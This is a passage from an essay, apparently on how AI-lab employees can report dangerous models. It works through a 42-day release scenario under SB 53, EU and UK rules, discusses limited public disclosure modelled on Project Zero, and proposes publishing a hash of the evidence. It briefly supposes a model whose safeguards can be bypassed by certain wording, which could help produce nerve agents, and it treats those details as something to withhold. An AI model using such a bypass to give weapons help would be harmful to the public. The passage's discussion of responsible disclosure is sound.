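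Outsiders can check almost nothing in the article. It doesn't name the models, include any test results or specify what share of staff "many" represents. Readers have to trust the reporter's judgment of the sources, and a regulator who wanted to follow up would not know whom to interview. Coxon put his name to his claims and answered questions at a public hearing, but he had less to reveal. Neither warning would meet De George's condition for a duty to go public, which is having documents that would convince an impartial observer.

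A confidential report can contain such documents. If some of the two dozen had also sent the test results to the attorney general or to CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, officials could have compared the results with the companies' public statements while the article created pressure to do so. The Theranos case roughly combined the two approaches, since Erika Cheung was in touch with both a reporter and the regulator. Anonymity was still understandable, because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn in a dispute over information they shared with outside groups, and California would not protect anyone whom a company identified as a source for a news article.

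### A model that ships in 42 days

Suppose a covered employee at a large frontier developer in California believes that a model due for release in 42 days can help someone make a nerve agent. The employee reports the danger internally today, day 0. The EU deadline does not apply to the employee but appears below for comparison.

| Day | What is due |
|---|---|
| 7 | Acknowledgement, under EU rules |
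| 30 | First monthly update, under SB 53 |
| 42 | The model's release |
| Up to 91 | The quarterly summary reaches the board, under SB 53 |
| 98 | Reply, under EU rules |

Only the acknowledgement and the first monthly update are certain to arrive before the release, and neither has to resolve the concern. The update can report only that the investigation continues. If the report is equally likely to be made on any day of the quarter, the board has a 42 in 91 chance, or about 46%, of receiving its summary before the release. An EU-style reply would come eight weeks after the release.

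The employee therefore can't wait for each step to finish before starting the next, and has to run them in parallel. If the company and then the authority each took the full time EU law allows for a reply, the two steps would take about 196 days.

On day 0, the employee files the internal report, asks for it to reach a director before the quarterly summary, and contacts a lawyer. The report to the attorney general or CAISI should follow within days. California law doesn't require an employee to wait for the company's answer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally holds its first review within 30 days. At that pace, an authority that received a report after day 12 would probably not review it until after the release.

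The employee also needs to prepare any public statement during this period, because a lawyer may need time to remove trade secrets from it. Day 30 is a natural point to decide whether to publish it. If the monthly update explains why the danger isn't real, or the company postpones the release, there is no reason to go public. If the update offers neither an explanation nor a remedy, and no official has been in touch, the employee still has 12 days to go public before the release.

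Anyone who issues a public warning at that point has to ask for something achievable in 12 days. Congress had not produced a bill three weeks after Coxon's posts, despite their enormous audience. But the company can postpone a release within a day, and large customers can ask it to. Naming one test that the company should repeat before release would probably do more than calling for legislation.

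The employee in California would go public without protection. Someone in the EU could not use the deadline route until around day 98 at the earliest, and before then would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger. A worker in Britain could point to 30 days without an adequate answer as evidence that going public was reasonable.

The warning keeps most of its value until day 42 and may then lose much of it at once, so the 10% monthly loss assumed earlier fits this case poorly. The size of the drop depends on how the company releases the model. If customers use it through the company's servers, the company can still restrict or withdraw it. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can get them back, so the case for going public before day 42 is far stronger.

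### When the details would help an attacker

Suppose the employee knows a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. Publishing that wording would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. The unilateralist's curse applies fully to these details, but much less to a statement that only says a problem exists.

Some computer security researchers announce that a flaw exists before they publish its details. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details. Since July 2025 it has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected, when it sent the report and when the 90 days end. This tells the public that a problem exists and who is responsible for fixing it, while revealing very little to attackers.

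The employee could publish a similar statement, saying that the model failed a safety test for dangerous weapons, that the company has known since day 0, that a government body has the evidence, and that the release is due on day 42. It should not name the weapon, describe the method or identify the part of the system that failed. An attacker can learn where to start from even a short hint, so the employee should have someone else, ideally a lawyer working with a technical expert, check the wording.

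The full details must reach CAISI or the attorney general on day 0, since they will be the only outsiders able to check the claim. CAISI is the better choice for the technical part because its staff test models. Any public statement should come before the release on day 42 if possible. Until then outsiders can't use the model, so knowing that it has a weakness does them little good. From that day, thousands of people could start looking for it. If the release has already happened, the employee should normally give the company and the authority a short time to fix the flaw before going public.

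Readers can't tell whether a statement this limited is true, which is also the weakness of the Axios accounts, and the attorney general's office normally refuses to confirm or deny an investigation. The employee can make the claim easier to verify later by publishing a digital fingerprint of the evidence, a short code that anyone with the document can calculate but that doesn't reveal its contents. If the company later denies having known, an official with the original can show that the employee's evidence existed when the fingerprint was published. The fingerprint can't show that the evidence is right, so someone with the expertise to judge it still has to read it in confidence.
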